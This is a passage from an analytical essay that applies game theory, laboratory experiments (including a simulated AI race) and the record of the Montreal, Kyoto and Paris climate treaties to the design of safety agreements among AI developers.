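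Suppose two countries, A and B, always negotiate a total limit of 100 units of emissions and divide it so that both end up with the same amount of energy. Each unit of emissions provides one unit of energy. If neither country has wind power, each gets 50 units of energy. If A builds 20 units of wind power at a cost of 2 each, there are 120 units of energy to share. A gets an emission limit of 40 and B gets 60, so both have 60 units of energy. If energy is worth 3 a unit, A spends 40 to gain 30. The wind power is worth 60 in all, but B receives half of that, so A would not build it.

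The prospect of talks discourages investment in a second way. If countries expect an agreement to reduce the damage from climate change, each has less reason to invest in reducing it. Harstad finds that investment can fall so far that repeated short agreements leave everyone worse off than no agreement. This is more likely when there are many countries and when clean technology is expensive and lasts a long time. The countries would then do better if they could promise never to negotiate, but they could not keep such a promise because all of them gain from a deal once they have made their investments.

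A longer agreement reduces the problem. If A and B fix their limits at 50 each before A invests, A keeps all 20 units of its wind power for as long as the agreement lasts. It then spends 40 to gain 60, so it invests. As the agreement nears its end, the next talks begin to discourage investment again. Harstad therefore recommends tighter limits for shorter agreements, so that parties need clean technology to get enough energy.

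Long agreements also have drawbacks, since nobody knows what the right limits will be decades from now. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that when parties care more about the future, an agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach. A concession worth 1 unit a year is worth up to 20 units over twenty years, so each side has more reason to hold out for better terms.

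Short agreements work badly, but they can discourage free-riding. In Harstad's model, a coalition prefers a long agreement when it has many members. If some countries stay out, it may choose a short one and hope that they join next time. The prospect of a short agreement gives a country more to lose by staying out, so the coalition can be larger than it would otherwise be.

An agreement that limited AI development but left investment free could have the same hold-up problem. If developers negotiated a new limit on risky releases every year, a developer that had invested in better safety methods could meet a strict limit more cheaply, so its rivals could press it to accept one. Expecting this, it would invest less in those methods before the talks. If the agreement instead limited computing power for capability research, rivals could put the same pressure on a developer that had learned to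 earn more from its existing models.

Fixing the limits for ten years would protect these investments, but AI changes too quickly for anyone to choose sensible limits that far ahead. Developers could instead agree that every revision will set the same limit for all of them, however much each has invested. A developer would then keep most of the benefit of its own safety methods, as long as its rivals did not renegotiate this rule.

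Investment also affects whether parties keep an agreement. Harstad finds that a country with plenty of clean energy gains less by exceeding its emission limit, so a self-enforcing agreement may need to require more investment than would otherwise be efficient. But such a country is less willing to punish others by raising its own emissions. If the main difficulty is getting countries to invest at all, the best agreement may have to penalize those that invest too much.

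## Experiments on races and on negotiated contributions

The models discussed so far assume that developers work out their best choice and act on it. To see how people behave in such games, researchers have volunteers play them for real money. One recent experiment simulated an AI race, but its players could not talk or make agreements. Most experiments with negotiation come from research on climate change.

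### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran online races between randomly paired participants, each playing the role of a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Safety investment here means the progress and pay that a player gave up by choosing Safe.

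A winner could still lose all its earnings from the race to a setback. The maximum risk, for a winner that had chosen Unsafe every time, was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. A winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected participants to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk.

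The researchers then added the 10 percent version, in which participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the 60 percent version is weak evidence that risk matters, because they recruited the new participants later and 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the earlier group. The difference is not statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age and sex.

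The maximum risk may have mattered little because a player needs to take very little risk to win. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once finishes with 9.5 steps to the rival's 9 and wins the whole prize. The chance of a setback is then only a ninth of the maximum. The player can expect about 103 units if the maximum is 60 percent and 99 if it is 90 percent, compared with 59 from playing Safe in every round.

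### What players reacted to

Fernández Domingos and Han next looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. They had not preregistered these analyses, so the results are hypotheses for further experiments to test.

The clearest pattern is that players followed their rivals. If a player in a level race has just chosen Safe and has a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe next, that chance rises to about 65 percent when the rival has just chosen Unsafe. However, some pairs may have been less careful than others from the start, which would make the two players' choices look connected even if neither was reacting. The statistical model that the researchers had registered allows for these differences. It estimates a rise of only 7 percentage points, which narrowly misses statistical significance.

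The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent. This result is significant only if the analysis also includes each player's first-round choice. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when ahead. Participants who began with Unsafe also chose it more often later, but that effect falls just short of significance when the analysis includes the rival's behavior.

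To interpret these patterns, the researchers simulated a population of players with four strategies. One always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and the other two start with Safe and Unsafe respectively and then copy the rival's last move. When players strongly favor the strategy with the highest payoff, always playing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy, and at 90 percent it is to start Safe and then copy. The real participants were much less consistent, and the simulation fits their choices only if it includes a lot of randomness.

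Only the winner lost anything from a setback, so the experiment did not test a shared catastrophe. Players therefore had no reason to care whether a rival won safely, unlike the developers in the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

### A loss that everyone shares

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, studied a shared loss. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If the fund fell short, the players had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing it.

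At a 90 percent risk, this is an assurance game. If every player gives €20, each keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each keeps only €4 on average. But a player who gives €20 while the others give nothing has wasted it. At a 50 percent risk, players who give nothing also keep €20 on average, so they have no financial reason to contribute.

Most groups missed the target. Only about half succeeded even at a 90 percent risk, when players knew that they would probably lose nearly everything they had if they failed, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which describes the game and a later experiment with the same rules.

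Groups do better when they can talk. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a version in which each player proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own before the first and sixth rounds. Neither was binding, but everyone could see who was keeping their pledge. Nine of ten groups reached a known target of $120.

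The improvement from about half to nine in ten may not be due entirely to talking, since the two experiments took place in different countries. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment that tested the effect of talking directly. Its software made three players in each group give the maximum for three rounds while the other three gave nothing. Without communication, the players who had started out richer kept giving much less. When players could make pledges, the richer ones signaled that they would make up the difference, and many more groups avoided the loss.

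In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about mood and prospects improved results and helped the more cooperative players keep giving when the group was behind, but had no effect on committed free-riders. This matters more with four AI developers than in a large group, because one developer that ignores the talks is a quarter of the industry.

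### Not knowing where the danger begins

The successful players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They found that fear of crossing a known danger threshold made cooperation almost certain, even when players did not know how bad the damage would be, but that cooperation usually collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold was.

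In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg measured how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to undermine collective action. Players in groups of ten announced proposals and pledges, then played a single round. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, everyone lost €15. Hurlstone and colleagues report the results, with ten groups in each row.

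| Where the threshold was | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 80% |
| Somewhere from 145 to 155 | 40% |
| Somewhere from 140 to 160 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 135 to 165 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 | 0% |

The payoffs explain most of this pattern. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, net of the €0.05 it would have returned. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the group is about to buy exactly 150 chips, holding one back costs the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth only €0.15 to the player. A chip is worth €0.75 when the range is 20 chips wide, and it is worth buying only if the range is narrower than about 16. At a width of 10 it is worth €1.50, and some groups succeeded, though only half as many as when the threshold was certain.

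Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information could help groups that started out uncertain about their target. They told 30 groups that the target would be a random amount between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, ten of these groups learned that it would be between $84 and $156, and another ten that it would be between $108 and $132. To compare all the groups, the researchers counted how many contributed at least $120, the average target.

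| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| The target was $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| It was between $0 and $240 | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| The range narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| The range narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the difference between seven successes and three could be due to chance. The harm from uncertainty is better established. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, contributions averaged €121 with a known target and €101 with an unknown one, almost the same as in the first two rows.

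Even after the narrow warning, only two of ten groups gave the $132 needed to be completely safe. An equal share of that was $22 per player, just $2 more than an equal share of $120.

AI developers are closer to the groups with the widest range. Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be before it was dangerous enough to justify a pause. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this problem, because its firms can pace at a known safety threshold. Better tests of dangerous abilities could narrow the range, but in both experiments narrowing it moderately achieved little. Developers might find it easier to agree on a limit they can all measure, such as the computing power used in a training run, even if it is only loosely related to the danger. Each would still have to believe that crossing the limit was worth avoiding.

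### Separate pledges or one minimum for all

Negotiators also have to choose what to negotiate about. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared three designs in groups of four. The players differed in how much money they had, what contributing cost them and how much they gained from the common project. They decided whether to join the talks, exchanged proposals, and then invested.

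In the first design, each player committed only to their own amount, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. In the second, the players had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each player. In the third, each player proposed one minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal bound everyone who took part. The table gives results for 212 people when the experimenters enforced all commitments. Commitments and investments are percentages of the amount that would have been best for the group, averaged over everyone, including those who stayed out.

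| What the players negotiated | Took part | Commitment | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's own amount | 83% | 40% | 45% |
| A separate amount for each, by unanimous vote | 88% | 33% | 48% |
| One minimum for all | 82% | 73% | 83% |

The lowest-proposal rule works because it makes a high proposal safe. No participant can be bound to contribute more than it proposed. In Barrett's four-party model, a contribution costs its maker 2.5 and gives 1 to each party, so a party that promises one more contribution on its own loses 1.5. But if all four take part and the party with the lowest proposal raises it by one, all four contribute one more, and that party pays 2.5 and receives 4. With three participants it still gains 0.5, and with only two it loses 0.5.

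Talks that required unanimous agreement on separate amounts failed for a different reason. Players reached an agreement only 43 percent of the time, because each preferred a deal in which the others paid more. The agreements they did reach were good, at 87 percent of the best level. This supports Nordhaus's case for negotiating one carbon price instead of a separate limit for each country.

Participation was also slightly higher than theory suggests. In Barrett's four-party example, one party stays out, so participation is 75 percent. In the experiment, 82 percent joined the talks on a common minimum, though the comparison is rough because the experiment's players were not identical.

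When nobody enforced the commitments, a common minimum again did better than the other two designs, although selfish players would have invested nothing in any of them. The common minimum also gained the most from enforcement. A safety minimum that developers only promised to keep might therefore still do better than separate promises, but much of its advantage would depend on enforcement.

The result also depends on every player gaining from a high minimum. A player that prefers that nobody invests can propose zero and leave the others with no obligation to invest. An AI developer that thought the risks were small might do this, and the others would have to exclude it or ask a government to set the minimum.

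### From volunteers to companies

In both kinds of experiment, many people are conditional cooperators, who do their part if others do. In the race, this helped Unsafe choices spread from one player to the other. Under the lowest-proposal rule, the same tendency favors cooperation, because a player who raises a proposal can count on the others to match it. The evidence from the race is weaker, because it comes from unplanned analyses and depends on the statistical model.

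The climate games have no prize for coming first, so a player who contributes less than the others keeps more money but takes nothing from them by getting ahead. In the race, the prize was worth far more than all the round payments combined. The success of pledges in the climate games is therefore better evidence about developers in an assurance game than about developers who each expect a large reward for finishing first.

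The players could also see more than developers can. Both players in the race saw each other's choices and accumulated risk after every round, and Hurlstone and colleagues showed every contribution to the whole group. None of these players could make progress in secret, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well an agreement would survive the hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

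Companies may also be less generous than volunteers. Participants in the race could earn a bonus of at most £5, and those in the Australian experiment earned about $20 on average. In the study by Schmidt and Ockenfels, selfish players would have committed nothing voluntarily, but the actual participants committed 40 percent of the best amount. A company that answers to investors, with billions at stake, might behave more like the selfish player. Individual pledges would then work less well than in the laboratory. An enforced common minimum would lose less of its effect among companies that joined, because raising it is in their own interest, but more companies might refuse to join.

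The volunteers were also strangers with no dealings outside the game. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* notes that Schmidt and Ockenfels's players negotiated over a computer network without meeting, and that their instructions never mentioned climate change. The heads of frontier developers know one another and remember past dealings, which could make it easier for them to trust a promise or harder to forgive a broken one.

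An experiment closer to the situation of AI developers would combine a prize for finishing first with a catastrophe that hurts everyone, and let players make agreements they can secretly break. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding some parts of such an experiment to their race, including monitoring, binding commitments and a coordinated slowdown.

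## What the climate agreements achieved

Governments negotiating over the climate face the same problem as the volunteers in the laboratory games, but with far more at stake and no experimenter to enforce their promises. Three large treaties show what they have achieved. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, many of which are also powerful greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrialized countries. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target.

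| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has obligations | Every member, with extra time for developing countries | 37 industrialized countries and the EU | Every member |
| What they must do | Phase out listed chemicals by fixed dates | Keep emissions within a national limit | Set a target and replace it every five years |
| How others check | National data, and air samples taken by scientists | National data, reviewed by foreign experts | National reports, reviewed by foreign experts |
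| Cost of a breach | Possible loss of trading rights | A tighter limit in the next period | None |
| Cost of staying out | No trade in the chemicals with members | None | None |
| Measured effect | Use of the chemicals fell by about 98% | Estimates run from nothing to a 10% cut in members' emissions | No reliable estimate |

A fall in pollution after a treaty is weak evidence that the treaty caused it. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the treaty, and most of their disagreements are about that estimate.

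### Phasing out CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

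The original Montreal Protocol required industrialized members to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could wait until 2010. Members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, so one country cannot block a change.

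Members also stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped selling to them. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers as more of the world joined. Developing countries still objected that they would have to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They gave it 160 million dollars for the first three years and promised another 80 million if China and India joined. Both did so by 1992. By 2009 every country in the United Nations was a member.

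The effects of the trade threat and the money can't be separated, because countries faced both at about the same time. Members also never had to keep up the trade ban against a major producer, so the threat was either very effective or unnecessary.

When a country breaks the Montreal Protocol's rules, the other members usually offer help before they punish it. Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other members gave it more time but restricted its CFC exports, and foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

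Someone later violated the agreement in secret. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up its inspections, and by 2019 emissions were back to about their earlier level. Scientists could detect the violation without entering a factory because CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for decades. Even so, the violation went on for about five years before anyone published proof.

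The treaty has also slowed global warming. Velders and colleagues (2007), in *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*, estimated that by 2010 the treaty would be preventing emissions equivalent to roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about five times the cut that Kyoto required. The estimate depends on their assumption that production of the chemicals would otherwise have grown by 2 or 3 percent a year. If countries would have given up CFCs anyway, the treaty prevented fewer emissions than this.

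### Was the ozone problem easy?

Many economists think Montreal succeeded because the ozone problem was easy, and the American figures support this view. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares official and academic estimates. The US government expected to gain 3,575 billion dollars from the treaty, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at a cost of 21 billion. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, it would still have gained 1,373 billion. It therefore had no collective action problem, because cutting was its best choice regardless of what other countries did. For Kyoto, Sunstein cites an estimate that the United States would have paid 325 billion dollars for a benefit of 12 billion.

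In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) found that 61 countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s looked much like what each would have done in its own interest. They thought the early Montreal Protocol may mostly have recorded decisions that governments had already made.

The data cover only the years of the cheapest cuts, such as replacing the propellant in spray cans. Finding a new coolant for every refrigerator and car was harder, and in 1987 the chemical industry had nothing ready to sell for many of these uses. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. Substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs.

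The treaty gave companies a reason to resume the search for CFC substitutes. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned possible substitutes. Both rose sharply after 1987 compared with patents and articles about industrial chemicals that the treaty did not cover. Easy substitution was therefore partly a result of the treaty and cannot fully explain its success.

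The American calculation also did not apply to poorer countries, where many people wanted their first refrigerator and had less to gain from preventing skin cancer. These countries joined after the treaty's members offered them money and threatened to restrict their trade. The ozone problem was much easier than climate change for the rich countries that started the treaty, but the treaty had to change the incentives of many other countries.

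Some of the substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not deplete the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent over about three decades, using the same trade rules and fund.

### Kyoto's targets and the countries that left

The Kyoto Protocol required much more expensive changes, because almost every part of an economy uses fossil fuels. Its limits for 2008 to 2012 covered six greenhouse gases and averaged 5.2 percent below 1990 emissions. A country that exceeded its limit could buy permits from another member or pay for cuts abroad. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits.

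The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such arrangement a few months before the talks ended. The United States signed anyway but never ratified, and President George W. Bush's rejection of the treaty in 2001 almost kept it from taking effect. Kyoto could take effect only if its members included at least 55 countries and accounted for at least 55 percent of industrialized countries' 1990 emissions. The United States had produced about 36 percent and Russia 17 percent, so if both stayed out, the rest would reach only 47 percent. With the United States out, this minimum-participation clause gave Russia a veto. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

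Russia gave up little by joining. Its limit was its 1990 emissions level, and its emissions had plunged since then with the Soviet economy, so it received a huge surplus of permits without doing anything.

Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level. They were nearly a fifth above the 1990 level when its government announced in December 2011 that it would leave the agreement. The environment minister said that staying would mean buying about 14 billion Canadian dollars' worth of permits. Any member could leave with a year's notice, so Canada was out before its limit could be enforced. Kyoto's penalty for exceeding a limit was a tighter limit in the next period, which could not affect a country that had already left.

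All 36 countries that still had limits under the Kyoto Protocol at the end of its first commitment period complied with them. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that nine of them did so only by using permits or credits from abroad. The 36 don't include Canada or the United States because neither was a member at the end of the period.

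Fewer countries took part in a second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created it took legal effect on the last day, 31 December 2020. The European Union and the United Kingdom still beat their targets by a wide margin, according to a briefing by the Air Pollution & Climate Secretariat (2024), an environmental group that argues Kyoto was a success. Norway and Switzerland met theirs with permits or credits from abroad.

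### Whether Kyoto lowered emissions

The simplest test compares emissions in countries that had limits with emissions in countries that did not. This can easily mislead, because the countries' emissions may already have been growing at different rates. Suppose one country's emissions grow by 1 percent a year and another's by 3 percent, both before and after the first country joins the treaty. Ten years after it joins, its emissions are 10 percent higher and the second country's are 34 percent higher. A researcher who assumes that both would have grown at the same rate without the treaty would wrongly conclude that the treaty cut the first country's emissions by 18 percent.

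Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *What a Difference Kyoto Made*, tried to avoid such errors with an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a country joins the treaty but has no other influence on its emissions. They used membership in the International Criminal Court, because countries that worried about their sovereignty tended to avoid both the court and Kyoto, and the court has no direct effect on emissions. In later work with this method, they estimated that the treaty cut members' carbon dioxide emissions by 7 to 10 percent. However, a government that favors international courts may also favor renewable energy, and might have cut emissions without Kyoto.

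In *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2015), Almer and Winkler argue that estimates of this size come from the error in the example. Emissions in countries without limits were already growing faster before 1997. Almer and Winkler instead used a method called synthetic control. For each of 15 Western countries, they built an artificial twin from a weighted average of places without limits, such as 40 percent of one and 60 percent of another. They chose the weights so that the twin's emissions and economy matched the real country's as closely as possible before the treaty. If the real country's emissions then drop below the twin's, the difference is the estimated effect.

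The study found no lasting, statistically significant difference for any of the 15 countries. The result was the same whether it measured from the treaty's adoption in 1997, each country's ratification, or the treaty's entry into force. As a check, the study applied the same method to Poland and found a clear effect from the collapse of the Soviet Union, so the method can detect a large change.

Almer and Winkler preferred to build the twins from US states, which are rich, industrialized and had no part in Kyoto's permit trading. But American power companies began to replace coal with cheap shale gas toward the end of the period, which would lower the twins' emissions and could hide part of Kyoto's effect. A cut of a few percent is also hard to detect in a single country, because recessions and mild winters cause changes of that size.

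*The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) used a version of the method to estimate the average effect across members. This version first estimates the hidden trends shared by countries without emissions limits, then how closely each member usually follows them. According to an interview in Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, members' emissions were about 7 percent below what Maamoun would have expected without Kyoto.

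Ngo and Tiwari describe the whole literature as inconclusive, partly because countries ratified at different times. An effect of a few percent fits most of the evidence, because it would show up in an average over many countries but be too small to detect in a study of each one.

Some of the emissions that members cut may have moved abroad. If a member closes a steel mill and imports the steel from China, its own emissions fall but the world's may not. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) estimates the carbon released in making traded goods, and finds that members' imports from countries without limits contained about 8 percent more carbon because of the treaty. It compares individual industries and trading partners, which helps to separate the treaty's effect from the general growth of trade. The two are still difficult to separate because China joined the World Trade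 Organization in December 2001 and most members ratified Kyoto in 2002.

### Carbon trading in Europe

The European Union started a carbon market in 2005 to meet its Kyoto target, and the market now covers 30 countries. A power station, steel mill or airline must hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and the number of permits falls each year. For example, suppose two power stations each emit 100 tonnes and receive 90 permits. The first can cut emissions for €20 a tonne and the second for €80. If permits cost €50, the first station cuts 20 tonnes and sells its 10 spare permits to the second. Total emissions fall by 20 tonnes at a cost of €400. If each station had cut 10 tonnes itself, the same reduction would have cost €1,000.

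A company that is 1,000 permits short pays a fine of at least €100,000 and must still buy the missing permits, which cost €70,000 when the price is €70 each. Governments and courts collect the money, so the arrangement doesn't need to be self-enforcing in the way a treaty does. A country could escape only by leaving the market, which for an EU member means leaving the Union.

*The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) estimates that the market cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 percent of total emissions. For years the market had looked like a failure, because governments had given out too many permits and a recession had reduced demand for them. The price was mostly below €10 between 2012 and 2017. Bayer and Aklin point out that a low price can be a sign of success, because companies that have cut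 their emissions need fewer permits.

Bayer and Aklin used a form of synthetic control to estimate what each sector would have emitted without the market. The 2008 recession hit heavy industry especially hard, so a difference between sectors could partly reflect the recession rather than the policy. Studies of individual plants are more convincing on this point, because small plants are exempt and researchers can compare them with similar plants just large enough to need permits. Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2023) made this comparison in *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system on carbon emissions and economic performance*, and found that plants in the market cut their emissions by about 10 percent between 2005 and 2012, with no resulting loss of profits or jobs at the firms that owned them.

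The European result is compatible with the studies that found no effect of Kyoto in single countries, because a saving of 3.8 percent is too small for such studies to detect reliably. Bayer and Aklin note that the saving is almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto. Without Kyoto, the European Union might not have built the market, so the treaty deserves some of the credit. But much of the measurable reduction comes from the part of the system in which governments can fine companies.

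Most studies of the European market have found little or no leakage, probably because factories that faced foreign competition received most of their permits free. This kept them in Europe but gave them a subsidy worth billions. The European Union is now replacing the free permits with a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity.

Suppose a tonne of imported steel caused 2 tonnes of emissions, European permits cost €75 per tonne of emissions, and the maker had already paid €15 per tonne at home. At the full rate, the importer would owe €120. Foreign governments therefore have a reason to charge for carbon themselves and keep the money. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market. Unlike the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club, the European charge depends on the carbon in each product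 and leaves most imports alone, so it puts much less pressure on other countries.

The charge took effect in January 2026 at a small fraction of its full rate, which it will not reach until 2034. Importers will make their first payments in 2027. It is too early to measure the charge's effect on emissions, and most published figures are forecasts.

### Pledge and review in Paris

After Kyoto, governments gave up on negotiating national limits. The Paris Agreement uses pledge and review, in which each country sets its own target, reports on it and is compared with the others. Every five years, each country must submit a new pledge that goes further than the last. There is no penalty for missing a target, and a committee can ask a country why it is late but cannot punish it. Supporters hoped publicity would embarrass the slowest countries and each government would promise more when it saw others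 doing so.

*An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) found that, in the laboratory, players set higher targets and pledged more when groups reviewed one another's pledges, but they did not contribute significantly more.

Real pledges remain far below what the agreement's goals require. By the end of August 2026, 154 parties had submitted new pledges, according to a UN summary reported in Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). About 40 had not, a year and a half after the deadline. If countries keep these pledges, global emissions in 2035 will be 6 percent lower than in 2019, or 9 percent lower if they also meet the targets that depend on foreign aid and other conditions. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60 percent, and limiting it to 2°C would require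 37 percent, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a separate estimate each year. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarizes the October 2026 figures, which use 2025 as the starting point. Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024.

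| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries keep their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Smallest overshoot of 1.5°C still possible | 18% | 45% |

UNEP now considers it impossible to keep warming from passing 1.5°C. In its best case, warming peaks at 1.7 or 1.8°C around the middle of the century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives UNEP's projections for less ambitious cases. Warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue. It would be 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their long-term net-zero targets.

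The difference between the first two figures is only 0.2°C, so the pledges commit countries to little more than they are already doing. The theory predicts this kind of broad but shallow treaty. The gap between pledges and policies shrank in 2026, but mainly because UNEP dropped the American pledge from its calculations.

### The United States and the Antalya summit

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice, and faced no penalty. UNEP had estimated in *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) that the departure would cancel about 0.1°C of progress.

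American emissions began rising again before the departure took effect, growing by 133 million tonnes in 2025 because people used more electricity and power companies burned more coal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026), this was 70 percent of the total increase in the 124 countries where emissions rose. It was also about as large as the average annual reduction from the European carbon market between 2008 and 2016, as estimated by Bayer and Aklin. Membership had not restrained American emissions, so leaving can explain little of the rise.

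The remaining members met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 for the annual UN climate conference, COP31. They failed to agree on a main political statement after almost 50 extra hours of talks, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The draft acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others wanted it to repeat a 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels.

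Accounts differ on who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and note that many of those countries would have accepted the draft even though it did not mention the harm they expect from Europe's border charge. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the European Union then objected to wording on trade. The European Union said the draft weakened earlier promises, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*.

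The conference adopted dozens of narrower decisions, including rules for carbon markets and for a fund that helps poor countries adapt. But it reached no consensus on its program for faster emission cuts or on guidance about what national pledges should contain. Both will return to the agenda in Addis Ababa in November 2027. The failure did not cancel any country's pledge, since governments make their pledges separately. But it showed how little members can add to those pledges when the most reluctant or the most ambitious can block a decision, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten their schedules by a vote.

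### Cheap solar power as a rival explanation

UNEP is more positive about the agreement's first ten years. According to the executive summary of its 2025 report, expected warming under current policies has fallen from just under 4°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement to just under 3°C. UNEP gives the agreement much of the credit, but says that part of the improvement in its 2025 projections came from changes in method.

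Emissions have also grown more slowly, by an average of 0.8 percent a year since 2016, compared with 1.7 percent from 1990 to 2015, according to Carbon Brief. If the earlier rate had continued for nine years, emissions in 2025 would have been about 8 percent higher, a difference of nearly 5 billion tonnes. The Paris Agreement does not account for all of the slowdown, because China's construction boom also slowed, the pandemic closed factories, and clean energy became cheap. Almost every country joined the agreement, so researchers have no comparison group to help them separate these causes.

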